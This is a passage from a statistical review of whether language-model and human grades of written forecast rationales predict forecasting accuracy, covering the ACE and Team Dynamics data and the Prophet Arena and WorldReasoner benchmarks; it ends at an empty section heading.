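The 2022 result about comparison classes reappears unexpectedly in the weight for Inside View, the failure to consider past cases. That weight is −0.027 in the forecaster-level composite, while Statistical Reasoning, the EQM that covers base rates, has a weight of only 0.001. The two overlap, so LASSO may be getting most of their shared information from Inside View. Only 19% of rationales showed any statistical reasoning, compared with 77% for causal reasoning.

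The researchers predicted whether each of 50 patterns would correlate positively or negatively with accuracy. Among the correlations significant at p < 0.001, 21 of 23 (91%) were in the predicted direction at the forecast level, and 34 of 36 (94%) were at the forecaster level. Across all 50 patterns, including those with weak correlations, 80% were in the predicted direction at both levels.

The researchers' two wrong predictions at the forecaster level were both about habits they expected to be bad. Adjusting Up (raising a baseline probability) had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, and Wallowing in Uncertainty (complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast) had a correlation of 0.12. Perhaps people who admit that a question is hard are less likely to be overconfident about it.

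These hit rates are impressive, but several of the researchers had studied ACE for years and already knew something about the data when they made their predictions. For example, they expected first-person writing to go with better accuracy and third-person writing with worse, partly because the 2022 paper had found this in ACE rationales. The patterns also overlap, so the 34 correct predictions are not all independent successes.

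### Why forecasters are easier to predict than forecasts

The gap between 0.19 and 0.51 comes largely from luck. Suppose a grade measured a forecaster's skill perfectly, but luck moved the score on a single forecast five times as much as differences in skill did. The correlation between the grade and the score on one forecast would be

1/√(1 + 5²) = 0.20

Averaging over 25 independent questions divides the luck by √25, or 5, so it now matters only as much as skill. The correlation becomes

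1/√(1 + 1²) = 0.71

Over 100 questions, the correlation would be 0.89. The grader is equally good in all three cases, and only the noise in the outcomes differs. A correlation of 0.19 therefore doesn't show that the grader judges reasoning poorly, and it would be unfair to compare it with a perfect 1.

Averaging a forecaster's rationale grades over a season also helps, because one-off problems, such as a grader misreading a rationale or the forecaster writing one in a hurry, tend to cancel out.

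The forecast-level measure scores only a person's first forecast on a question, while the forecaster-level measure scores their forecasts until the question resolves. Someone who keeps updating as news arrives can therefore improve their score on the second measure but not on the first. If careful writers are also careful updaters, some of the 0.51 will come from updates they made after writing the rationales.

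The higher figure applies only when a grader has many rationales by the same forecaster. A grader learns much less about a stranger from a single rationale.

### How the grades compare with a track record

In their second study, Karvetski and colleagues compared the EQMs with other predictors of accuracy. For each of the three pairs of adjacent ACE seasons, they fitted the composite weights on the first season and tested them on the second. The table gives the average correlations.

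| Predictor | With a single forecast's accuracy | With a forecaster's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| EQM composite | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Composite of older text measures | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Every predictor is far better at predicting a forecaster's overall accuracy than the accuracy of a single forecast. Even a person's past accuracy, the best predictor of their accuracy over a season, predicts only very weakly whether their next forecast will beat the crowd. The EQM composite predicted this slightly better than past accuracy did, and it was ahead in all three pairs of seasons.

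Past accuracy is clearly the best predictor of who will forecast well over a season. The EQM composite predicts about as well as the size of a person's updates. Unlike either measure, it can be used before a person has a track record or has revised any forecasts.

Part of the 0.55 may reflect how active forecasters were rather than their rationales. The researchers multiplied each forecaster's accuracy by the share of the season's questions they had answered, so that people who answered only a few would count as close to average. They also included the number of questions answered as a predictor when fitting the forecaster-level EQM composite.

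The table also considers each predictor separately, so it doesn't show how much a grade adds once someone's past accuracy is known. If the grades mostly identify people who already have good records, they will help predict how accurate newcomers will be but add little for veterans.

### Could the grader have remembered the outcomes?

GPT-4o may have learned the outcomes of some ACE questions in training, which could inflate the correlations. For example, if it had learned that North Korea's six-party talks did not resume, it might grade a confident "no" as well supported and mark a confident "yes" as Extreme Confidence, even if the two rationales were equally well argued.

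The fourth study deals with this by using questions that resolved in summer 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ends, so the model could not have learned the outcomes in training. Karvetski and colleagues took the forecasts from Team Dynamics, a group forecasting experiment run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and used only those that people made alone, before they met their teams.

People also forecast quantities rather than the probabilities of events. For each quantity, they gave a median, a value they thought it had a 25% chance of falling below, and one they thought it had a 75% chance of falling below. The researchers reworded five of the EQM descriptions to fit this format. They measured accuracy by ranking everyone's forecasts on each question, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

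Composites that used the ACE weights without refitting had a correlation of 0.16 with accuracy across 42,809 forecasts, and 0.46 across 2,221 forecasters who had at least ten rationales each. The corresponding correlations in ACE were 0.19 and 0.51. If the ACE results had come mainly from remembered outcomes, the correlations should have fallen much further on these questions, where there was nothing to remember. Because the accuracy measures differ, the small drop isn't a precise estimate of how much memory contributed, but memory can't have been the main source of the ACE results.

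The new test also avoids a weakness in the first study's forecaster-level analysis. The researchers split that data into fitting and testing sets by forecaster-season, so someone who took part in two seasons could appear in both sets. The Team Dynamics study had different forecasters and questions.

Its main limitation is that it had only 24 questions. Thousands of people forecast each one, but they were all predicting the same outcomes, so the sample is smaller than it looks. If most of the quantities happened to stay near their recent values that summer, everyone who habitually predicts little change would have done well. Averaging out that kind of luck requires more questions rather than more forecasters.

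### Weak forecasts are easier to spot than strong ones

The grades are much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasts by composite score into nine equal-sized bins and calculated the average accuracy in each. Forecasts in the lowest bin were, on average, 0.13 Brier points worse than the median of the forecasts made just before them. In the third bin the gap was 0.04, and accuracy differed little among the bins above it.

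The curve for forecasters was similar but less steep. Those in the lowest bin had an average normalised score of −0.19, where zero is the average for everyone who answered the same questions. The average reached 0.05 in the third bin, then rose more slowly. The table shows how much accuracy improved between the lowest and highest bins within each third of the grades. The units differ between rows, so values can only be compared within a row.

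| Sample and unit | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE forecasts (Brier points) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| ACE forecasters (normalised score) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Team Dynamics forecasts (rank, 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Team Dynamics forecasters (average rank) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Brier scoring may account for some of the asymmetry in the first row, because when the median forecast is close to the outcome, a forecaster can do much worse than the median but only slightly better. If the median is 10% and the event doesn't happen, the median scores 0.01, so even a perfect forecast beats it by only 0.01. A forecast of 90% scores 0.81, which is 0.80 worse than the median.

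That can't be the whole explanation, because the asymmetry also appears in the Team Dynamics data, where ranks leave as much room above the middle as below it. A more general reason is probably that mistakes are easier to see than insight. Rationales can show that a forecaster is guessing, has ignored the deadline or has picked a number that contradicts the argument. They are much less likely to show which of two careful forecasters has read the situation correctly, especially if they are short.

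A grader would therefore be a poor replacement for a talent search that keeps only the top 2% of forecasters. It could remove many of the worst candidates but would have trouble ranking the rest. For the same reason, filtering individual forecasts by grade did little to improve a crowd's median, which already limits the influence of a few bad forecasts.

### Do the graded habits cause better forecasts?

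None of these correlations shows that better reasoning in a rationale leads to a more accurate forecast. Able people may write clearer rationales and also forecast better for some other reason, such as knowing more about politics. Effort could also produce the correlations, since someone who takes care over a rationale probably also follows the news.

There is some evidence from ACE that effort matters. People who wrote at least one usable rationale in a season averaged a normalised score of 0.06, and those who wrote on at least ten questions averaged 0.13. Working conditions may matter too. Karvetski and colleagues (2022) estimated that putting forecasters in teams raised their standardised accuracy by 0.18, and teams also wrote more complex rationales. The positive weight on Teaming Agree may therefore partly reflect having teammates to help.

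However, effort can't explain the results if it just means writing more. In ACE, rationale length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts (less than 0.01), and a correlation of only 0.24 with the accuracy of forecasters. In the 2022 estimates, process accountability added about 21 words to a rationale but only 0.04 to accuracy, while teams added only about 9 words but improved accuracy much more.

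Stable ability doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. In the season-to-season comparison, the grade on a particular rationale correlated with that forecast's accuracy at 0.16, compared with 0.11 for a composite based on the same person's average EQM scores. If the grades reflected only stable ability, the average should have predicted accuracy at least as well, because it is less noisy. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two composites had different weights and the grader could see each forecast's probability.

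The cause may not matter to someone who only wants to identify good forecasters, because a grade that reflects ability or effort is still useful as long as people keep writing as they did before. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to teach the graded habits or reward people for them.

The best evidence on cause comes from an experiment within ACE, which Karvetski and colleagues reanalysed in an appendix to their 2026 paper. The Good Judgment Project had randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course in probability, which covered comparison classes, averaging estimates, extrapolating trends and avoiding common errors such as overconfidence. Because assignment was random, the trained and untrained groups should have started with similar ability and motivation. The researchers compared 214 trained forecasters with 199 untrained ones, all new to their season.

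Trained forecasters wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words to the others' 29. After adjusting for length and for the number of patterns they were testing, the researchers found that training raised the scores on five EQMs:

- Statistical Reasoning
- Statistical Causal Blend, which combines statistics with a causal argument
- Best Practices, such as analysing past trends
- News or Data Easily Accessible
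- Fact Based.

The same five patterns stood out without adjusting for length. Scores on Gut Based and Simplification Bias fell, but after adjusting for length, those drops could have been due to chance.

This shows that the grades change when people learn to reason differently, or at least to write differently, so they don't just measure fixed talent. One weakness is that only people who wrote rationales could be graded, and the training may have affected who chose to write them.

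The trained forecasters were not more accurate, however. Their normalised scores averaged −0.12, compared with −0.13 for the untrained group. The trained group was well ahead in the first of the three seasons (−0.07 versus −0.46), but the groups were small enough that this could have been luck, and the lead did not last.

The habits may still be useful. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from about −0.18 to 0.20 standard deviations. The 2022 analysis, which used far more data, estimated the benefit of training at 0.09 on a similar scale, and this experiment could easily have missed an effect that small.

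The five pattern scores that the training raised also have little or no weight in the forecaster-level composite. Four have a weight of zero, and Statistical Reasoning has a weight of 0.001. Even if the composite measured the causes of accuracy perfectly, these increases would barely have changed its prediction. A better experiment would target patterns with large weights, for example by training people to match their probabilities to their arguments, and would include enough forecasters and questions to detect a small gain in accuracy.

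## How well do human readers pick out accurate forecasts from rationales?

Human readers are weak judges of how accurate a single forecast is, though they are better at judging forecasters. The main evidence is two large sets of ratings, one from ACE and one from the Team Dynamics experiment. Karvetski and colleagues correlated both sets with accuracy and compared them with their EQM composite, a weighted sum of a language model's scores on reasoning patterns.

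| Dataset | Accuracy measured for | Human ratings | EQM composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 5,190 forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| ACE | 141 forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Team Dynamics | 42,809 forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Team Dynamics | 2,221 forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 |

If ratings and accuracy follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.07 means that someone who always picks the higher-rated of two forecasts will pick the more accurate one only about 52% of the time. For single forecasts, the composite had a much higher correlation in ACE but a slightly lower one in Team Dynamics. For forecasters, it had the higher correlation in both.

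### The ratings in ACE

In ACE's last season, the raters who used the CHAMPS KNOW scale read rationales that appeared as tips on a parallel forecasting platform. Karvetski and colleagues kept the tips that answered yes/no questions and had at least ten words and three ratings. That left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, on 87 questions. They fitted the EQM weights on the three earlier seasons, so no outcomes from the test season went into the composite.

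The tips differed from typical rationales. *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017), which studied ratings from the same system, explains that writers could mark a comment as potentially useful to others. The tips averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the main ACE sample. But the forecasts that came with them were no better, scoring on average 0.06 Brier points worse than the median of the forecasts just before them, compared with 0.04 worse in the main sample.

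Ratings did little to separate these forecasts by accuracy. Those in the lowest-rated ninth were 0.10 points worse than the median, which is only 0.04 below the average tip. The lowest ninth by EQM score were 0.18 points worse. Accuracy did not rise measurably with the rating within either the middle third or the top third of the ratings.

The researchers judged each forecaster by the average rating of at least ten rationales, which left only 141 people. The composite's lead, a correlation of 0.50 to 0.40, was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.097). With a minimum of five rationales, the sample grew to 242 people and the lead was 0.48 to 0.36 (p = 0.028). With a minimum of one, it grew to 409 and the lead was 0.42 to 0.26 (p < 0.001). The lead is therefore probably real, but a correlation of 0.40 is still useful.

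### What the raters rewarded

Individual raters agreed little with one another (kappa 0.24). Merging the five grades into three lowered agreement to 0.20, so an overly fine scale does not fully explain the disagreement. The average rating was still easy to predict. Predictions from a LASSO model using the EQM scores and rationale length had a correlation of 0.74 with it, far higher than any correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts.

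Longer rationales tended to get higher ratings, but length had almost no relationship with accuracy. The square root of the word count had a correlation of 0.62 with the average rating and −0.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. Taking the square root gives extra words less weight in longer texts, so adding 75 words to a 25-word rationale counts as much as adding 125 words to a 100-word one. The Fact Based pattern had a similar correlation with ratings, at 0.64.

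Length had the largest weight in the LASSO model. A rationale one standard deviation longer than another, with the same pattern scores, had a predicted rating 0.18 points higher on the five-point scale. The next largest weights were 0.13 for Fact Based and 0.08 for News or Data Easily Accessible. No other pattern had a weight above 0.04.

People who wrote longer rationales in ACE were somewhat more accurate overall, so a preference for length is reasonable when the aim is to find good forecasters. This may partly explain why the ratings worked much better for identifying accurate forecasters than for identifying accurate forecasts.

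The raters also judged most reasoning patterns sensibly. They tended to give higher ratings to concrete reasoning and attention to the deadline, and lower ratings to gut feelings, oversimplification and one-sided use of evidence. Karvetski and colleagues calculated how strongly each pattern, and length, correlated with ratings and with forecast accuracy. Across these features, the two sets of correlations correlated at 0.45.

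The raters gave features the wrong weights. The researchers ran two regressions on the same features, one to predict ratings and one to predict accuracy, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets of weights. This probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the features overlap and single-forecast accuracy is noisy, so chance will have shifted many of the accuracy weights. The largest differences are still informative. For example, Extreme Confidence had the largest weight of any feature in the accuracy regression, and it was negative, but its weight in the ratings regression was close to zero.

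*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites older studies of groups in which people made similar mistakes. Confidence and talkativeness misled them about who the experts were. Length may be the written equivalent of talkativeness. The ACE raters did not reward confidence, but they failed to mark it down.

### Tips that readers liked and tips that helped

A writer can offer a valuable fact and still make a poor forecast, so the accuracy of that forecast is a harsh test of readers' usefulness ratings. Schwartz and colleagues could also test whether a tip helped its readers, because readers could revise their own forecasts right after rating it. Readers did not know who had written the tip, so the writer's reputation could not sway them.

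The researchers measured the influence of 8,498 tips, meaning how often readers changed their forecasts after reading them. For the 4,317 tips that prompted at least one change, they also measured benefit, the share of those changes that improved accuracy. Ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with influence but only 0.01 with benefit, and the correlation between influence and benefit was 0.06.

Chang and colleagues found that most of the changes readers made were improvements, so the tips were not useless. But the ratings barely predicted which tips would help most.

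Noise may partly explain the low correlations, because many tips prompted only one change and so had a benefit score of either 0 or 1. For a cleaner test, Schwartz and colleagues set aside 500 tips that had each prompted more than three changes. Among these, length had a correlation of 0.02 with benefit, while a model trained on the words, grammar and topics of other tips reached 0.21. The text therefore contained some information about which tips would help that length did not capture. The 0.01 correlation for ratings comes from the noisier full set, so the true link could be somewhat stronger.

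The researchers also examined which language was associated with each measure, after adjusting for length. Tips with numbers, quotations and references to news articles got higher ratings and had more influence. More beneficial tips contained more words such as "no" and "unlikely", and more conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas", which can qualify a claim. "Unlikely" may help partly because many of the events in forecasting questions never happen, so lowering a probability often makes a forecast more accurate.

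Karger and colleagues proposed contests in which a rationale earns credit for moving readers' forecasts closer to the eventual outcome. A contest could instead give credit for any movement, which can be measured long before the outcome is known. But that would mostly reward persuasion, and in these results persuasive tips were hardly more likely than others to improve a reader's forecast.

### Is the comparison with the model fair?

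In ACE, GPT-4o's input included the forecaster's probability, which the human raters didn't see. This gave GPT-4o an advantage on "Forecast and Rationale Align" and "Extreme Confidence", the two patterns with the largest weights in the forecast-level composite. A reader with only the text can't tell whether "the talks will probably fail" came with a forecast of 25% or 1%. The raters may have seemed indifferent to extreme confidence partly because they couldn't see the probabilities.

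A fair test would either show people the probability or remove it from the model's prompt. Karvetski and colleagues did neither, so we don't know how much seeing the probability helped the model.

The composite also had the benefit of weights fitted to past outcomes, while the researchers used the average human rating as it stood. One way to even this up is to let past outcomes correct the raters' preference for length. When two predictors have correlations r₁ and r₂ with accuracy, and r₁₂ with each other, the best weighted sum of the two has a correlation R with accuracy, where

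R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

For ratings and length, r₁ is 0.07, r₂ is −0.03 and r₁₂ is 0.62. This gives an R of about 0.12, up from 0.07 for ratings alone but still well below the composite's 0.23. The best weighting adds points for a high rating and subtracts points for length, so it favors rationales that readers rated higher than their length would predict.

Memory could explain some of the remaining gap. Even if it was not GPT-4o's main source of information, it could have given the model an advantage over people who read the tips while the questions were still open.

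The human raters and the model also had different tasks. The raters gave one broad grade, and the project did not ask them to guess whether the forecast would beat the crowd. The ACE results therefore show that the EQM method beat one particular way of using human readers, but not that GPT-4o reads rationales better than people do. To compare human and machine reading rather than two different rubrics, researchers could have people score the same sixty patterns as the model and fit weights to their answers too.

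### A different result in Team Dynamics

In Team Dynamics, memory gave the model no advantage, and the human raters had a simpler task. They were participants in the experiment and rated other people's rationales from 1 to 5 for how much each one helped them update their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues used only rationales with at least three ratings.

On single forecasts, the human ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, compared with 0.16 for the composite. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it was small and the study had only 24 questions, so a different set could easily reverse it. More notably, the human ratings did much better than in ACE, where their correlation was 0.07.

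People were also better than the model at separating good forecasts from very good ones. On the study's 0-to-1 accuracy ranking, average accuracy rose by 0.03 from the lowest to the highest bin in the top third of human ratings, compared with 0.01 in the top third of EQM scores. In the bottom third, it rose by 0.07 for both.

It isn't clear why the ratings improved so much. Asking whether a rationale is helpful may work better than asking how well it applies a ten-item checklist. The raters may also have had more information. Karvetski and colleagues do not say whether raters saw the writer's forecast beside the rationale. If they did, they could have compared it with their own and given lower ratings to estimates that looked far-fetched. Even if they didn't, the text may often have revealed the forecast, since people predicting a quantity naturally mention its current value and where it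 seems to be heading.

The raters still preferred longer rationales. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.53 with the square root of the word count, higher than with any EQM. Fact Based was next at 0.43. A model the researchers had fitted to the ACE ratings predicted the new ratings with a correlation of 0.54, barely better than length alone. The preference for length would have helped the raters if longer rationales came with more accurate forecasts in this experiment, but the published results do not include the correlation between length and accuracy.

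For forecasters, the composite scored clearly higher, 0.46 to 0.33, perhaps because averaging over many rationales doesn't remove a consistent preference for people who write at length.

### Do more readers or better training help?

Averaging ratings from more readers helps only up to a point, because it removes readers' individual quirks but not the preferences they share. The ACE correlation of 0.07 already comes from averages of about eleven ratings, which have a reliability of about 0.84. Dividing 0.07 by √0.84 gives about 0.08, the correlation that a perfectly reliable average would have with accuracy. Multiplying that by √0.33, where 0.33 is the correlation between two raters' scores, gives about 0.04 for a single rater. Going from one reader to eleven therefore raises the correlation from about 0.04 to 0.07, and adding thousands more would raise it only to about 0.08.

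Training can make graders agree more. Much of the evidence comes from the US intelligence community, which adopted written analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, in reforms after the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. The standards include explaining uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternatives. Official evaluators grade reports against them, mostly on a scale from "poor" to "excellent".

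In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) tested a version of this scale with postgraduate students. The students graded reports on made-up intelligence problems that contained all the information needed to solve them. In the first experiment, 41 students read the scale and then graded 27 reports, with three students grading each report. The reliability of the three-person averages was 0.29, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The students' grades correlated at 0.29 with those of experienced evaluators who knew the problems well.

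In the second experiment, 36 new students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on grades for a practice report. They then graded 13 other reports alone. Reliability rose to 0.61, and so did the correlation with the experienced evaluators.

The gain may be smaller than it looks. The reliability figure comes from only ten reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.89. The researchers picked the reports that had produced the lowest agreement in the first experiment, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat without any training. Members of the same practice group also graded the same report, so they may have learned to agree with one another without learning a standard that other groups shared.

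Marcoci and colleagues judged that training had a negligible effect on the reliability of graders working alone, and they advised against leaving any assessment to a single analyst. The trained students' reliability fell from 0.61 to 0.49 when the researchers gave some standards more weight than others.

The experienced evaluators agreed well with one another (the average of three evaluators' ratings had a reliability of 0.79). They had helped test the online platform where the reports were written, and had spent a lot of time there discussing the problems and reports. Their agreement may therefore come as much from those discussions as from their expertise.

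None of these figures measures accuracy. Marcoci and colleagues left for later work whether reports with higher grades contain more accurate judgments. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, found no published research before 2017 on whether the scale measures what it should. He also describes a study whose raters felt that the scale encouraged box-ticking, in which a tired or bored grader looks for surface signs that a report follows the standards. For example, a grader might check for a heading that says "Assumptions", which is much easier than working out what the assumptions are and judging whether the analyst has separated them from the evidence.

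The ACE ratings come closest to testing expertise against real outcomes. The raters were experienced, knew the questions and had a well-developed checklist, but their pooled grades were still poor predictors of which forecasts would be accurate. Specialists with more time or a better rubric might do better.

Combining people with a model grader may be more useful than adding more people. Applying the earlier formula to the published correlations gives the best result possible from a weighted sum of human ratings and the EQM composite in each dataset. For single forecasts, it is 0.23 in ACE, no better than the composite alone, and 0.22 in Team Dynamics, where human ratings alone reach 0.19. For forecasters, it is 0.55 in ACE and 0.48 in Team Dynamics, compared with 0.50 and 0.46 for the composite alone. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use weights fitted to each dataset after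 the fact. The gains are modest and require at least three people to read every rationale.

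## Do the grades work for forecasts written by language models?

Grades may be less useful for forecasts written by language models than for those written by people, but there is too little evidence to be sure. All four studies that Karvetski and colleagues published in 2026 used rationales from human forecasters. Recent studies of models' reasoning, such as those from the Prophet Arena and WorldReasoner benchmarks, use their own measures, so they don't test the EQMs.

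### Why results on people may not transfer

Half of the human rationales in ACE had 35 words or fewer, and many were little more than guesses. Language models write far more. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, language models that can search the web and take other steps on their own. One agent wrote an average of about 41,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, most of it reasoning. Such text nearly always cites facts, considers both sides and mentions the deadline, so most of it will show the patterns that graders reward.

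This creates a problem statisticians call range restriction. A measure correlates less with an outcome when the cases barely differ on that measure. Height helps in basketball, for example, but it poorly predicts which professionals score most, because nearly all of them are tall.

A standard formula estimates the size of the effect. If a grade has a correlation of r with accuracy in a varied group, and the standard deviation of grades in a new group is u times as large, the correlation in the new group is

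u × r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

In ACE, the EQM composite correlated at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy and at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. If the grades of model rationales varied half as much as those in ACE, the correlations would fall to about 0.28 and 0.10, and if they varied a quarter as much, to about 0.15 and 0.05.

The formula assumes that accuracy rises steadily with the grade. In the human data, accuracy rose mostly among the lowest grades, so the link between grade and accuracy could be even weaker for models whose rationales all resemble the better human ones.

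Model rationales still contain mistakes, but they can be hard to spot. In an example from Chai and colleagues, an agent forecast whether Campbell's, the soup company, would report adjusted earnings above $0.39 a share the next day. The agent cited analysts' estimates of $0.39 to $0.40, noted that they had been falling, weighed this against the company's guidance, and gave a probability of 34%. A grader using the EQMs would probably give this rationale high scores for Fact Based, Statistical Reasoning and Timing.

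As part of its argument, the agent centred the likely earnings on $0.39, with a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3 cents, and put the chance of at least $0.40 at 30% to 35%. But the question's rules rounded earnings to the nearest cent, so $0.395 would be enough. With the agent's own figures, a normal distribution gives a chance of about 43%. The agent had other reasons to go lower, so correcting the error might not have changed its forecast much. Still, a grader who only checks whether a rationale uses statistics would miss it. Separating one model's good forecasts from its bad ones may require checking the reasoning itself, which is much harder than looking for signs of care.

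### Prophet Arena: grades for five models

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, compared grades with accuracy using Prophet Arena, a benchmark of live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. People on Kalshi trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the prices imply probabilities. Every model received the same news and market prices for an event and returned probabilities with a short rationale.

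The grader was Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic. It scored the reasoning from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on five dimensions:

- **Source selection:** how well the forecaster chooses among the sources provided.
- **Evidence extraction:** whether it finds the relevant evidence in them and interprets it with some depth.
- **Reasoning synthesis:** how well it weighs and combines the evidence.
- **Reasoning-to-prediction alignment:** how well the final probability follows from the argument.
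- **Recognition of uncertainty:** whether it identifies what could make the forecast wrong, including counterarguments.

The researchers graded forecasts on a random subset of 100 events. They reported Brier scores for that subset and for a larger set of 1,367 events.

| Model | Average grade | Reasoning synthesis | Brier score, 100 events | Brier score, 1,367 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 4.14 | 0.165 | 0.184 |
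| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.19 | 0.166 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 0.186 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 2.93 | 0.173 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 2.29 | 0.196 | 0.219 |

GPT-5 ranks first and Llama 4 Scout last by the grades and by both sets of Brier scores. On the 100 events, the Brier scores give the same order as the grades, except that Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 swap places. On the larger set, Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from second to fourth.

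The rank correlation, which measures how closely two orders match (1 is a perfect match), is 0.9 on the 100 events and 0.7 on the larger set. This is encouraging, but five models can finish in only 120 different orders, so a close match could arise by chance. A random order would have a correlation with the grades of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time, and at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

Much of the agreement also comes from Llama 4 Scout, which was clearly the weakest forecaster and wrote the weakest rationales. The grades are less informative about the other four models. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.95 points on reasoning synthesis, the largest gap between them on any dimension, yet their Brier scores on the 100 events differed by only 0.001. This pair is therefore poor evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that once models can find and extract evidence, further gains depend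 mainly on higher-order reasoning, though the conclusion may still be true.

Scores on individual dimensions show where the range is restricted. The top four models scored between 3.47 and 3.66 on evidence extraction, which hardly separated them, but between 2.93 and 4.14 on reasoning synthesis. A rubric for models should probably concentrate on criteria like synthesis, where they still differ, although a wide spread of grades is only useful if it corresponds to a spread in accuracy.

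Across the models the researchers tested, Brier scores were on average only slightly worse with market prices alone than with both prices and news. A model can therefore forecast well by staying close to the market price, whatever argument it writes. When models do this, their forecasts become more alike, and any link between accuracy and the quality of the reasoning weakens.

These are also averages for whole models, so they can't show whether a single model's better-graded forecasts were more accurate than its others. Someone who already uses the best available model needs that comparison to decide which of its forecasts to trust.

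The researchers checked Claude's grading by having human raters score 170 of the models' predictions with the same rubric. The raters didn't know which model had written each prediction or what grade Claude had given it. On each dimension, the average difference between the human scores and Claude's was less than half a point, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 4.

This shows that the model grader did not grade far more harshly or leniently than people, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed on which rationales were better. If human scores averaged 3.5 and mostly fell between 3 and 4, a grader that gave every rationale 3.5 would pass the same test. The top four models' average grades span only 0.47 points, so differences of nearly half a point between the grader and people could matter if they varied from model to model.

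Even if the grades matched human ratings perfectly, that wouldn't show that the grades are related to accuracy, because the pooled human ratings in ACE were barely related to the accuracy of individual forecasts.

### WorldReasoner: comparing reasoning with what happened

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) used hindsight to judge reasoning. It gave agents questions that had already resolved and set a pretend date, usually halfway between a question's opening and its resolution. Agents' news searches returned only articles from before that date.

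The researchers then had other AI agents study each question after its outcome was known. These agents collected articles, explained why the outcome occurred, and turned the explanation into a graph of dated events and their effects on one another. The five events with the greatest estimated impact on the outcome became the key events.

Two measures compare a forecasting agent's work with this reference. Key-event recall is the share of the five key events that appear in the agent's own causal graph. An event counts as a match only if its wording is similar to the reference and its date is within seven days of it. Source precision is the share of the agent's sources that also appear in the hindsight collection. Both measures test for something a good rationale should contain, though neither grades the written rationale itself.

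The main comparison covered six models and 120 questions. Chi and colleagues removed any question that opened before a model's training data ended, which left 525 forecasts in each condition. The table compares correct and incorrect forecasts.

| What the agent could do | Measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a causal graph, without search | Key-event recall | 5.1% | 4.7% |
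| Search, without a graph | Source precision | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and build a graph | Key-event recall | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Search and build a graph | Source precision | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Search and build a graph, one day before resolution | Key-event recall | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| Search and build a graph, one day before resolution | Source precision | 70.1% | 64.8% |

Without search, the quality of a forecast's causal reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the forecast was correct. Correct forecasts scored 0.4 percentage points higher than incorrect ones, and because each question has five key events, that is one extra key event in every 50 forecasts. With search and a graph, the gap was 2.8 points, or about one extra key event in every seven forecasts. The clearest difference was in source precision, where correct forecasts led by 14.6 points.

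Part of that lead may come from failed searches. Agents that used no sources got a source precision of zero, and agents that found nothing were probably also wrong more often. The lead also varied a lot by model. It was 29 points for Gemini 3 Pro, but for DeepSeek V4 Flash, incorrect forecasts had slightly better source precision than correct ones. Chi and colleagues caution that these samples are small.

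Some questions are also easier than others. If most of the important events have happened by the pretend date, an agent can list them and more easily predict the outcome. Recall and accuracy would then rise together even if every agent reasoned equally well. Comparing several agents on the same question would help separate good reasoning from easy questions.

Finding the right events did not guarantee a good forecast. When agents that could already search also had to build a graph, their accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%. One day before resolution, GPT-4o recovered nearly as many key events as Gemini 3 Pro (12.6% versus 13.3%), but it answered 66.9% of questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 79.6%. The researchers suggest that agents have trouble turning evidence into a probability. A rubric that only checks whether a rationale mentions the important factors would miss this weakness.

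The hindsight reference also has flaws. Human reviewers accepted only 336 of the 492 reference events they checked (68%). They rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event, and left the rest unresolved. They did not check every causal link or impact score.

The reference also depends on the outcome, because the agents that built it knew how each question had resolved and chose events that explained the result. A forecaster who expected the opposite result may have emphasised other events for good reasons at the time. For example, the risks someone lists before an election may be real even if none of them happens.

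This method can't grade a forecast about 2050, because the reference doesn't exist until the question resolves, but it can be used to test other grading schemes. A researcher could grade rationales on resolved questions with an outcome-blind rubric, then check whether the grades correlate with both key-event recall and Brier scores. If they did, that would be some evidence that the rubric rewards attention to the right causes.

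### Can agents reason badly and still be right?

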